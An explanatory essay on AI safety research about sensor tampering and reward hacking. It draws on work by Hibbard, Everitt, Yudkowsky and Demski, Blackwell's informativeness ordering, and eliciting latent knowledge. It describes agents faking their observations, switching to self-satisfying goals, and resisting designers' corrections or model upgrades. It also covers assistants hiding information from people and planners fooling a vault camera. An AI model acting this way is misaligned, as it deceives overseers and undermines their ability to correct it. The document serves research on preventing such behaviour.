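Hibbard tests the idea in a tiny world where a variable s is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of s, and it can use a "delusion box" to overwrite its own reading of s. If it leaves the reading alone, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it loses track of s and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the reading alone. An agent that scored points for matching the reading instead of s would write its own guess into the reading and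 score 1 every time.

The agent can find out for itself that s and the reading are different. If it overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the reading must have stored it. The diamond robot could learn this by taking the photo down and seeing that the shelf hasn't changed.

Hibbard shows this for only two examples. The approach also needs a specification of the goal, such as a description or a set of pictures, which the agent tries to match to something in its learned model, and it may find no match. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. If nothing in the store room ever changed unexpectedly, a robot that had an accurate model of its contents would have no reason to wipe its lens. Hibbard suggests that in less predictable settings, these agents may act to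 improve their ability to observe as well as preserve it.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Everitt and colleagues apply Hibbard's idea to reinforcement learners by making the reward function depend on the agent's belief state instead of its observations. Observations then matter only because they keep the agent's beliefs accurate. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent's first observations are accurate, and it can always remove the fakes later. Training its predictive model to forecast future observations encourages the model to keep track of the real diamonds, because they will come back into view. A reward function based on those beliefs can then reward only real diamonds.

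This depends on some future observation being able to reveal the truth. A belief state contains no information beyond the history it is based on. The infrared camera is a problem because, if glass and diamond look the same in every picture the robot could ever take, its model can predict all of them without representing the difference. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to seek evidence. A robot under that rule might keep its old camera to check its finds in daylight.

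The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and Hutter see this as a serious drawback, because the designers may not understand the agent's internal representation, especially if it is a neural network. They propose that the agent instead learn its utility function from the reward signal. For any state of the world, the agent predicts both the reward it will receive and the reward the true utility function would give, and it may take only actions that lead to states where the two predictions agree. This restriction prevents the diamond robot from taping up the photo, because the robot would be almost certain to receive a reward of 1 but would not be almost certain that a room with a covered camera is worth 1.

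Everitt and Hutter explain the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't make you any more confident that there is milk, although seeing milk should. If you decide to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you know in advance what you will see, so seeing it tells you nothing about what is in the fridge. They prove that an agent under this restriction maximises what it believes to be the true utility, not the reward. The proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and they leave open how designers could reliably specify the agent's starting beliefs about utility.

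### Judging changes by present values

A robot that can rewrite its image filter may also be able to rewrite its goal. It could decide to value pictures of diamonds, and taping up the photo would then achieve its goal. The usual safeguard is to have the agent judge every change to itself by its current values.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so will bring more utility than leaving the code as it is. Since leaving the code alone keeps open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, the machine doesn't just take the first small improvement. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. But it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove,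 and a robot could seldom prove much about a new camera in an unfamiliar room.

This rule preserves whatever goal the machine starts with, good or bad. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A machine with that goal could tape up a photo without breaking the rule if it could prove the photo would bring more reward. Schmidhuber notes that if the best course is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

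The agent also has to use its present values when it looks ahead. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of value function, which differ in how the agent evaluates its future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | its present or its changed self | adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
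| Ignorant | its present goals | its present self | indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | its present goals | its changed self | makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

Suppose the diamond robot's goal gives it 1 on every step when there is a diamond in the room, and the robot values each step at 0.9 times the step before. If it works honestly, there is a diamond in the room on six steps out of ten, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. The robot considers switching to a goal that gives it 1 whatever happens. If it switched, it would stop working, and there would be a diamond in the room on only one step in ten. A hedonistic robot scores the switch by the new goal, gets 10, and changes its goal. A realistic robot scores the switch by its current goal, gets 1, and keeps that goal. An ignorant robot also uses its current goal but assumes that it will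 go on working either way, so it gets 6 for both options and might choose either.

The 2016 paper has a similar example, in which a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its later self would then win fewer games. But Everitt and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the chessboard program, which supplies its observations. The designers therefore need both the present-values rule, which stops the robot from giving up its goal, and a goal about the world, which stops it from faking its pictures.

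One drawback of realistic agents is that they resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. Another is that they may modify themselves to stop exploring, or to stop learning what people value, if either activity lowers their expected utility as measured by their current utility function.

### The apricot problem

So far the designers have simply given the agent a goal about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this is hard in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. The designers want an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. Yudkowsky reduces this to a toy problem with a few variables:

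- E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- S is the camera picture, which depends on the environment.
- A is the agent's action.
- R is the reward, which depends on both the environment and the action.

During training, the designers confine A to a narrow range in which the agent can affect only some of the environmental variables. The rest stay at zero, and R always equals E₁. Later the agent gets a wider range of actions and can affect the remaining variables too. Some of these produce reward without an apricot, and more easily than an apricot does. They might represent a convincing fake or control of the button. Because getting apricots and getting reward always coincided in training, Yudkowsky expects an ordinary learner to switch to the easier method. He wants an agent that would use its new abilities to get better at providing apricots.

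The designers could train the agent to avoid tampering. They would repeatedly widen its range of actions, each time adding an easier way to fake the reward, and an extra signal, Q, would indicate when the agent had faked it. Then they would switch Q off, keep widening the range, and see whether the agent had learned not to tamper with the reward in general. Yudkowsky adds conditions to rule out trivial solutions. The agent must at some point also be able to interfere with Q. It must keep getting better at providing apricots, because otherwise it could pass the test by ceasing to learn. And it must be able to disturb every part of the picture that tracks the apricot, because otherwise it might have learned only to pursue a part it can't disturb.

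The alternative is to identify the hidden cause, E₁, among the causes of the agent's sense data while the agent is still passive. The designers would then build the agent to keep pursuing E₁ even after it could break the link between E₁ and the picture. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* makes the same point with strawberries. A teacher who shows an AI a strawberry means that a strawberry caused these pixels, not that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry.

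Yudkowsky thinks training against tampering is easier to try, but may only teach the agent not to commit one kind of interference itself. If a visitor tapes the photo to the diamond robot's lens, a robot that wants diamonds in the room would take the photo down, but one that has learned not to tamper may leave it there because the robot itself did nothing wrong.

### What the examples leave open

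The obvious way to point out a hidden cause to an agent is to show it examples. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski considers three approaches, using the case of an agent learning to build bridges.

In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier learns to recognize successful bridge-building in the agent's observations. An agent that pursues a high score from the classifier could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Trainers can add examples of this trick and label them as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

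Demski's next approach, model-utility learning, is close to Hibbard's. The agent learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well. A separate classifier learns which states of that model count as bridge-building. If the agent thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should now reject the plan for the right reason, because it doesn't involve building a bridge.

Demski objects that because people labelled the examples, "what the labellers marked as a bridge" fits them at least as well as "a bridge", and better if a labeller ever made a mistake. The first phrase refers only to situations that people recorded and labelled for this system, not to whatever people would call a bridge if asked. More examples can't rule this reading out, because one that did would have to be labelled both "a bridge" and "not a bridge".

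The argument about sensors still holds despite this objection, but it is much less reassuring. A robot that valued "what the labellers marked as a diamond" would still want an accurate camera, but it would use the camera to pursue the wrong thing.

In Demski's remaining approach, people evaluate the agent's hypotheses. They might classify made-up cases, including worlds with bridges but no labellers, where the two readings give different answers. But the agent would have to present its learned model in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

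### When an upgrade changes what beliefs mean

If the agent's goal refers to its model, a change to the model can change what the goal rewards. Hibbard points out that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate predictive model by making predictions with its present one. It has to compare how well the two models explain its history. A new model can pass this test and still change what the goal rewards.

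Everitt and colleagues show how this can happen with two models that encode the same belief differently. Suppose the diamond robot represents its belief about an object as two numbers, and the reward function returns the first. In the current model, the first number is the probability that the object is diamond and the second is the probability that it is glass. An object that is probably diamond gives (0.9, 0.1), for a reward of 0.9. After further training, the robot has a model that forecasts better but lists glass first. The same object now gives (0.1, 0.9), for a reward of 0.1, while an object that is probably a glass bottle stopper gives a reward of 0.9. The robot now has a reason to collect glass, although neither the room nor the reward function has changed.

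Whether the agent resists this upgrade depends on how it plans. Some agents consider that a new model will change their later choices. If the diamond robot plans this way, it expects to earn 0.6 per step by keeping its present model. If it accepts the new model, it will later fetch glass, which might be worth only 0.1 by the present model. So it refuses, even though the new model forecasts better. It would accept if someone updated the reward function at the same time to read the second number. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.

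Other agents plan as if their present model will make all their later choices. The robot then expects 0.6 whether or not the model changes, so it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Engineers can retrain the model without the robot resisting. But the robot also has no reason to improve the model or protect it from accidents, so the argument that the agent will look after its own perception doesn't extend to the predictive model.

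Both conclusions assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If engineers watch a display of the robot's beliefs, the model isn't private, and either kind of robot could gain by changing what the display shows. The indifferent agent must also assume that it won't use its future models as information about the world.

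Demski proposes keeping the training examples fixed and relearning the classifier whenever the model changes. For the diamond robot, relearning the classifier would be the matching update to the reward function. This works only if the new model still represents the distinction the classifier must learn. If the robot had only infrared pictures of its examples, no classifier could learn to tell the diamonds from the glass.

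### Trusting a successor that sees more

Engineers who understand the model can check for a swapped encoding. It is harder for an agent to approve an upgrade that will let it know things it doesn't know now. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent as trusting another agent, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the opportunity. The paper also adopts a requirement it calls the Vingean Principle, that an agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. This requirement matters for sensor upgrades because a robot that could predict every conclusion it would draw from infrared pictures wouldn't need the infrared camera.

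An agent that insists on proof will struggle to meet this requirement. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), such an agent has to affirm in advance that any judgement its successor might make is correct. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent can't prove this about a successor that reasons just as it does.

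Demski and colleagues avoid the obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world rewards agents for what they do, not how they think, and if the agent's separate choices don't work against one another. They aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that makes its choices one at a time trusts itself on the basis of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

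A theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is more directly relevant to better information. It concerns logical inductors, reasoners that refine their probabilities for mathematical statements as they compute longer. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above p, it already gives that statement a probability of at least p. By analogy, if the diamond robot learned that its later self would be more than 90% sure of a diamond on the top shelf, it should be about 90% sure now. The theorem gives the reasoner only limited precision about its later beliefs, because the version with exact precision is false.

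A logical inductor's later self has thought for longer about the same questions and is better informed about all of them. The robot with the infrared camera will know more about what is on the dark shelves but less about whether an object there is diamond or glass, so it should defer to its later self on where things are, but not on what they are made of. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also lists as unsolved the case where the agents don't share the same concepts for describing the world. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he is currently asking when one inductor should trust another.

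### How the four cases come out

A robot with a goal about real diamonds won't tape the photo over its lens, because that would block its view of the shelves and gain it nothing. Its designers don't have to list photos among the things it must avoid. It will wipe its lens in order to find diamonds, which is the reason its designers would give for wiping it.

Whether the robot chooses well between its cameras depends on what it knows at the time. Suppose it delivers six diamonds a day with its ordinary camera, and expects to deliver eight diamonds and three glass stoppers with the infrared one. If its goal doesn't penalize stoppers, it will swap. If each stopper cancels out a diamond, the infrared camera is worth only five diamonds a day, and the robot will keep the ordinary one. On this view, either choice is legitimate if the goal is right. But if the robot doesn't know that glass looks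 like diamond in infrared, it will swap because it expects more diamonds, and may never find out that it is filling the store room with bottle stoppers.

Whether the robot uses the alarm filter likewise depends on what it knows. A robot that knows what the stripes mean will keep them, because it needs to know when its pictures are unreliable. A robot that mistakes them for noise will remove them to see better, and this view gives no reason to object at the time of the change. The mistake is then hard to undo, because the robot has filtered out the evidence it would need to correct it.

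## Judging a change by how much information it adds

The robot could install the alarm filter by mistake whether it pursued reward or real diamonds, because it didn't know what the stripes meant. A designer could instead compare the readings before and after a change, ignoring what the robot wants and believes. On this view, a change is an upgrade if the new readings carry at least as much information about the world as the old ones, and tampering if they carry less.

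The statistician David Blackwell made this comparison precise in the early 1950s. His method applies to anything whose readings depend on the state of the world, such as a camera, a blood test or a weather forecast.

### Making a good sensor worse

Suppose the diamond robot picks up an object and a sensor reads either "diamond" or "not diamond". One sensor is right 95% of the time, whatever the object is, and another is right 80% of the time. Anyone with the 95% sensor can imitate the 80% sensor by rolling a die after each reading and reversing the reading on a six. The result is right with probability

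0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.8.

Rolling the die doesn't require another look at the object. A signal that someone could produce from another signal in this way is a garbling of it. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the formal definition. Sensor Q is a garbling of sensor P if, for every state s,

Q(z | s) = Σ g(z | y) · P(y | s),

where the sum runs over P's possible readings, y. P(y | s) is the probability of reading y in state s, and g is the rule for adding noise. The rule can depend on the reading but not on the state.

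According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackwell proved that if Q is a garbling of P, anyone who has P can carry out every strategy that Q would allow. Everyone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, also does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to gain or lose. Conversely, if every such person would do at least as well with P, then Q is a garbling of P.

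*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives another equivalent condition, that the better sensor spreads beliefs further apart around the same average. If half the objects are diamonds, the 80% sensor moves the robot's belief that an object is a diamond from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and the 95% sensor moves it to 0.95 or 0.05.

Replacing the 80% sensor with the 95% one is therefore an upgrade for any purpose. A sensor that always reads "diamond" is a garbling of every sensor, because anyone can ignore a real reading and write down "diamond".

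### Sensors that can't be ranked

Suppose another sensor never misses a diamond but also reads "diamond" for 40% of glass stoppers. Adding noise can't turn this sensor into the 80% sensor, or the 80% sensor into this one. To match the 80% sensor on diamonds, the noise would have to keep 80% of the "diamond" readings. But it would then also keep 80% of the false alarms, so glass would read "diamond" 32% of the time instead of 20%. In the other direction, a diamond can produce either reading on the 80% sensor, so noise could prevent every miss only by changing all readings to "diamond", including those for glass.

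The better sensor depends on the cost of each mistake. Let m be the cost of missing a diamond and f the cost of fetching glass, and suppose half the objects are diamonds. If the robot follows its sensor, the average cost per object is

- 0.1m + 0.1f with the 80% sensor, and
- 0.2f with the sensor that never misses.

The sensor that never misses is better exactly when m is greater than f. If f is at least four times m, the robot's best choice is to ignore both sensors and fetch nothing, so neither helps. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states the general rule that if two people with different payoffs would strictly prefer different sensors, neither sensor is a garbling of the other.

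The criterion can't rank even the 95% sensor above the one that never misses. The 95% sensor's average cost is 0.025(m + f), which exceeds the other's 0.2f once a missed diamond costs more than seven times as much as a fetched stopper. This is a serious weakness in the criterion, because real sensors usually differ in several ways at once, so almost any new camera will be worse than the old one for some purpose.

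A designer could rank every pair by a single number, such as the average uncertainty a reading removes, in bits. At even odds, settling whether an object is a diamond takes one bit. The 80% sensor supplies 0.28 bits and the sensor that never misses supplies 0.40. Emmons and colleagues prove that a strictly more informative signal always leaves less uncertainty on average, but a signal that leaves less uncertainty is not always strictly more informative. A designer who went by bits would choose the sensor that never misses even for a robot whose false alarms were very harmful.

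*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) proposes a ranking that keeps all of Blackwell's comparisons and adds some that his method can't make. The top rank goes to any sensor that would reveal exactly how common each state is. The 80% sensor qualifies. If a share q of objects are diamonds, it reads "diamond" at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6q, so anyone who knows the rate can solve for q. The sensor that never misses also qualifies, with a rate of 0.4 + 0.6q. Because the two sensors tie, the ranking doesn't help a robot that gets only one reading per object choose between them.

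### Why free information shouldn't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent should never turn down free information before making a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a diamond, −1 for fetching glass, and 0 for leaving an object alone. If each object is equally likely to be diamond or glass and the robot has no sensor, its expected reward is 0 whether it fetches the object or leaves it. With the 80% sensor, it fetches the half of the objects labeled "diamond" and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on each, or 0.3 per object overall. With the 95% sensor, it averages 0.45 per object overall.

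The general proof compares choosing after a reading with choosing before it. Let P(h, p) be the probability that the state is h and the reading is p, and let a(h) be the payoff of action a in state h. Then

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, p) · a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ P(h, p) · a(h).

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each reading, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the reading can still take the same action every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set the best tax regime for each American state instead of one for the whole country.

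They also set out the assumptions behind the theorem:

- Looking costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking doesn't affect anything on which the payoffs depend.
- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
- The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on exactly what it learns.
- The possible observations are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

The theorem says only that looking is best on average, as judged beforehand. An individual reading can still mislead.

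The first two assumptions often fail for robots. An extra camera drains the battery, and a bright inspection lamp might heat the object it lights. A designer can usually weigh such effects against the benefit. Ahmed and Salow are more interested in the other assumptions.

A clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, you can tell where the hand points only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you two bets, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. One wins if the hand's position is odd, and the other wins if it is even. Before looking, you give each bet a 50% chance of winning, so you decline both. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would make the wrong bet at every position, so you know in advance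 that looking will cost you 60 cents.

The possible observations overlap, which breaks the last assumption. You also can't tell exactly which observation you have made. If you knew your evidence was "51, 52 or 53", you could work out that the hand was at 52, because no other position gives that evidence. One objection is that people would give the middle position more weight, and looking is worthwhile for someone who gives it 80%. Ahmed and Salow answer that, with suitable prices for the bets, the problem remains whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25%.

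This failure seems less likely for a robot that stores its raw readings than for an agent that sees only its own rough conclusions. Two different stored readings are mutually exclusive, even if both are compatible with the same state of the room, and the robot can check which one it has.

Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample involves people who care about risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 settles each gamble, and the two options in each pair pay the same if the number is above 11. If the person learns that the number is 11 or below, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them they would be willing to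 take the option they now reject. By their present preferences, they should therefore refuse the information.

Agents with imprecise probabilities can have a similar problem. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to these agents under the plausible decision theories for them.

Ahmed and Salow offer a safer principle in place of Good's: an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent need not learn the answer. A robot whose gripper closes only on objects harder than glass would follow this principle even if the gripper sent it no reading. Good's theorem fails for the clock because looking at it doesn't let you match your bet to the hand's position.

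### Hiding things from a person who relies on you

Emmons and colleagues use Blackwell's comparison to decide when a helpful assistant interferes with a person's observations. They don't study how an agent affects its own observations. An action counts as interference only if a more informative action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Without this requirement, almost any useful work could count as interference, because the assistant could have spent the time explaining something instead.

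One of their examples involves CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. A person asks for a list of the versions they can install. Of ten versions, some are available, and some of those are compatible with the rest of the system. Only the assistant knows which are compatible, and it can't send a message. It can remove any combination of versions from the list, which gives it 1,024 possible actions. All but one of them interfere. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, because the person can then install any version they see.

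An assistant without private information never needs to interfere. In another example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run it, and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging back on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on even though this reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with private information doesn't need to interfere either if it can share that information in messages. They add that real messages take effort to read and people can misunderstand them.

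An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which matters little to them. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the person's choice shows whether they prefer graphics machines. The assistant needs to know this for a later, more important decision.

The third reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person picks an option worth u with probability proportional to e^(βu), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 1, the person gets 3.862 on average with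 the manual and 3.928 with the summary. The manual leads them to make more mistakes when only 1 is at stake, and the loss from those mistakes outweighs the gain from choosing more carefully when 7 is at stake. When β is low enough that the person chooses almost at random, more information is never worse.

These examples don't contradict Good's theorem if we judge whole policies. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions of CUDA, the shorter list is more useful than the full one, because it shows which versions are both available and compatible. The proof that the assistant never has to interfere in this sense relies on garbling. If a policy did interfere, the assistant could switch to a more informative one with the same effects, and the person could simulate the missing noise and act as before. So more information can't hurt, provided the person knows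 the assistant's policy and responds to it optimally.

A simulation measured the trade-off using a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees one of these numbers for every product, and the assistant sees the other for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the person chooses. The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

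If the assistant sees its number for two products, the set-up implies that a person who chooses at random gets an average payoff of 1.0 when the assistant hides nothing, and about 1.21 when it hides everything except the product it expects to be best. A person who always picks the highest number they can see averages about 1.33 without any hiding. Hiding one product raises this to about 1.35, but hiding three lowers it to about 1.29. If the assistant sees none of its numbers, each extra hidden product reduces the average payoff.

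They acknowledge that their definition has gaps. Hiding a fact the person already knows can count as interference, while replacing new information with such a fact may not count if the assistant couldn't have shown both. They consider these gaps minor for their own results, but a rule for real systems would have to close them.

More information can have other surprising effects when two parties are involved. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI that can act at once or first give a person the chance to switch it off. The AI can always defer to a perfectly rational person who sees everything. But if the person sees less, giving them some extra information can make the AI defer less, so a better camera for the supervisor might weaken supervision.

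The same definition applies when the agent alters its own sensors. The diamond robot interferes with its own observations if it could have had the same effect on the room while keeping a more informative picture. But it doesn't need to hide options from itself to discover its own preferences, and it needs to send itself signals only if its later self will have lost its memory. The third reason for interfering still applies, because a robot with limited computing power may do better with a simple picture than a detailed one.

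### When nobody can read the better signal

Blackwell's comparison measures what an ideal reader could get out of a signal, and the actual reader may get much less. Suppose the robot replaces its 80%-accurate sensor with one that is wrong 95% of the time. This is an upgrade by Blackwell's standard, because reversing every reading makes it right 95% of the time. But a scoring program that nobody has updated will take the readings at face value, so its accuracy will fall from about 80% to about 5%.

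An evaluator can also overreact to a sensor. Suppose fetching a diamond earns 1, fetching glass loses 9, and the supervisor treats any probability above 70% as certainty. Without a sensor, the odds are even, so the supervisor fetches nothing and loses nothing. With the 80% sensor, they fetch every object that reads "diamond". Each fetched object earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average, and half of all objects read "diamond", so they lose an average of 0.5 per object examined. A better calibrated supervisor would have seen that 80% was too low to justify fetching and ignored the sensor.

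*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) examines a broad class of updating rules that distort the correct probability in the same way whatever the signal. Bayes' rule is the only one in this class under which more information is never worse and is sometimes strictly better. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover most people or programs that read a robot's camera.

### Letting a better-informed source decide

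A stricter test would be whether the evaluator should act on the new readings as they stand. Philosophers have studied a similar question about experts. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose in *Deference Done Better* that you defer to a source if, for any decision, you would rather use its probabilities than your own. The source can be a person, a body of evidence or your own future self.

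They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and threshold t,

E[X | the source's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is your own expectation. In other words, if you learn that the source's estimate is high, yours should be high too.

A well-informed source can still fail this test. For example, you might think two possibilities, A and B, are equally likely, while the source gives whichever one is true only a 20% chance. If you let the source choose your side of an even $1 bet, you will always lose, while your own guess would break even on average. The source is like a sensor with its readings reversed. It carries useful information, because you could profit by betting against it, but you shouldn't defer to it.

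The test is less demanding than the usual rule, which requires adopting the source's exact probabilities once you learn them. That rule fails if the source might doubt its own reliability. Suppose the source gives A a 90% chance when A is true and gives B an 80% chance when B is true. The source is never certain which probabilities an expert should have, but its probabilities are always closer to the truth than your 50%, so you should let it decide.

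Most sources deserve trust only on some questions. A companion essay, *local trust*, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose forecasts of rain are always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Your own estimate of the chance of rain starts at 40%. If you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, you move to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. If you learn only that it is at least 75%, you move to 75%. For any bet on rain, you would still rather use her forecasts than your starting estimate, though you would do better by combining her forecast with what you already know. You would ignore her views on share prices.

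This gives a test for new sensors. The evaluator should switch to the new readings only for questions it would let them decide. It might let an infrared camera decide where an object is, but not what it is made of. Dorst and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that trusting a source on one question is enough to justify letting it make every decision that depends on that question. The test relies on the evaluator's beliefs about the source. An evaluator that wrongly thinks infrared pictures distinguish glass from diamond will trust them on that question too.

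### The four changes as signals

Wiping the lens is an upgrade, because a dusty picture is roughly a clean picture with blur and noise added. Recalibrating the camera is harder to justify by this measure, because a robot that knows a bump has turned its camera by four degrees can correct for this in its calculations. Turning the camera back then adds no information, and helps only because other parts of the system still assume the old angle.

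The taped picture is the clearest case of tampering. The camera now gives the same reading whatever is in the room, so its output is a garbling of every other camera's. This verdict doesn't depend on the robot's intent, and would be the same if a visitor had taped up the picture.

The designers can't rank the old camera and the infrared one by information alone. The old camera can't see the shelves in the dark, and the infrared one can't tell glass from diamond, so neither picture is a garbling of the other. To choose between them, the designers have to say how often the room is dark, how common glass stoppers are and how bad each mistake would be. They can avoid choosing by keeping both cameras. Either picture is a garbling of the pair, since anyone who has both can ignore one, so adding an infrared camera is an upgrade if it costs little and the robot can handle the extra pictures.

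This view comes closest to ruling out the alarm filter, but it also casts doubt on other filters. Any program that processes a picture without taking new data from the room produces a garbling of that picture, so a filter can't add information and can at best avoid losing any that matters. A filter that removes pure noise meets this standard because the noise was unrelated to the state of the world, but the alarm filter doesn't, since the stripes carry information about the camera.

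The designers still have to decide which facts count as part of the state. Most filters will fail if the state includes every detail of the room and the camera, but if it includes only whether there is a diamond in the picture, a filter could pass even if it erases a person standing in the doorway. The designers also need to know how the camera behaves when it malfunctions, or they will mistake the stripes for noise just as the robot did. A simple precaution is to store the raw pictures alongside the filtered ones, so that the robot can use the cleaner pictures and an engineer who later learns what the stripes mean can still find them.

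## Judging a change by what causes the new readings

Blackwell's comparison rates a camera by how its pictures vary across every state the room could be in, so it can't determine whether one particular picture is sound. A supervisor's screen could show the same picture of a diamond, pixel for pixel, whether the light came from a diamond or from a photo on the lens. If we judge readings by their causes, a reading is sound when it arises for the normal reason, and tampering is a change that produces the same reading for a different reason.

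People often can't see what caused the new readings. But an agent that predicted them correctly may have had to work out the cause, so much of the research tries to extract that knowledge from the agent.

### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

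An action can lead to a good video by stopping a burglar, or by leaving a fake diamond on the stand or feeding the camera a false picture. The raters can't follow the actions, so they rate the videos equally. But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one has gone, something in its calculations must reflect the trick. Information that a model uses but doesn't report is its latent knowledge, and researchers call the problem of getting the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

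Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but don't want to depend on them because a capable enough planner might get around them all. They also see an arrangement as unstable if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it.

If the designers of the diamond robot could read its predictive model in this way, they could check a change to the camera before the robot made it. They would ask whether the diamond in the new picture will also be in the room.

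### Two ways to answer the same question

The simplest way to question the predictor is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, so the designers train the reporter on those and hope its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a network of linked variables, but with different variables. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the burglar's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and puts its location into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to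 work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give the right answer whenever people would, so they score equally well in training. Any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, just as they favoured "what the labellers marked as a bridge" in Demski's example. The reporters disagree only after tampering that people can't detect, when the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. A planner guided by the human simulator would therefore still gain by fooling the camera.

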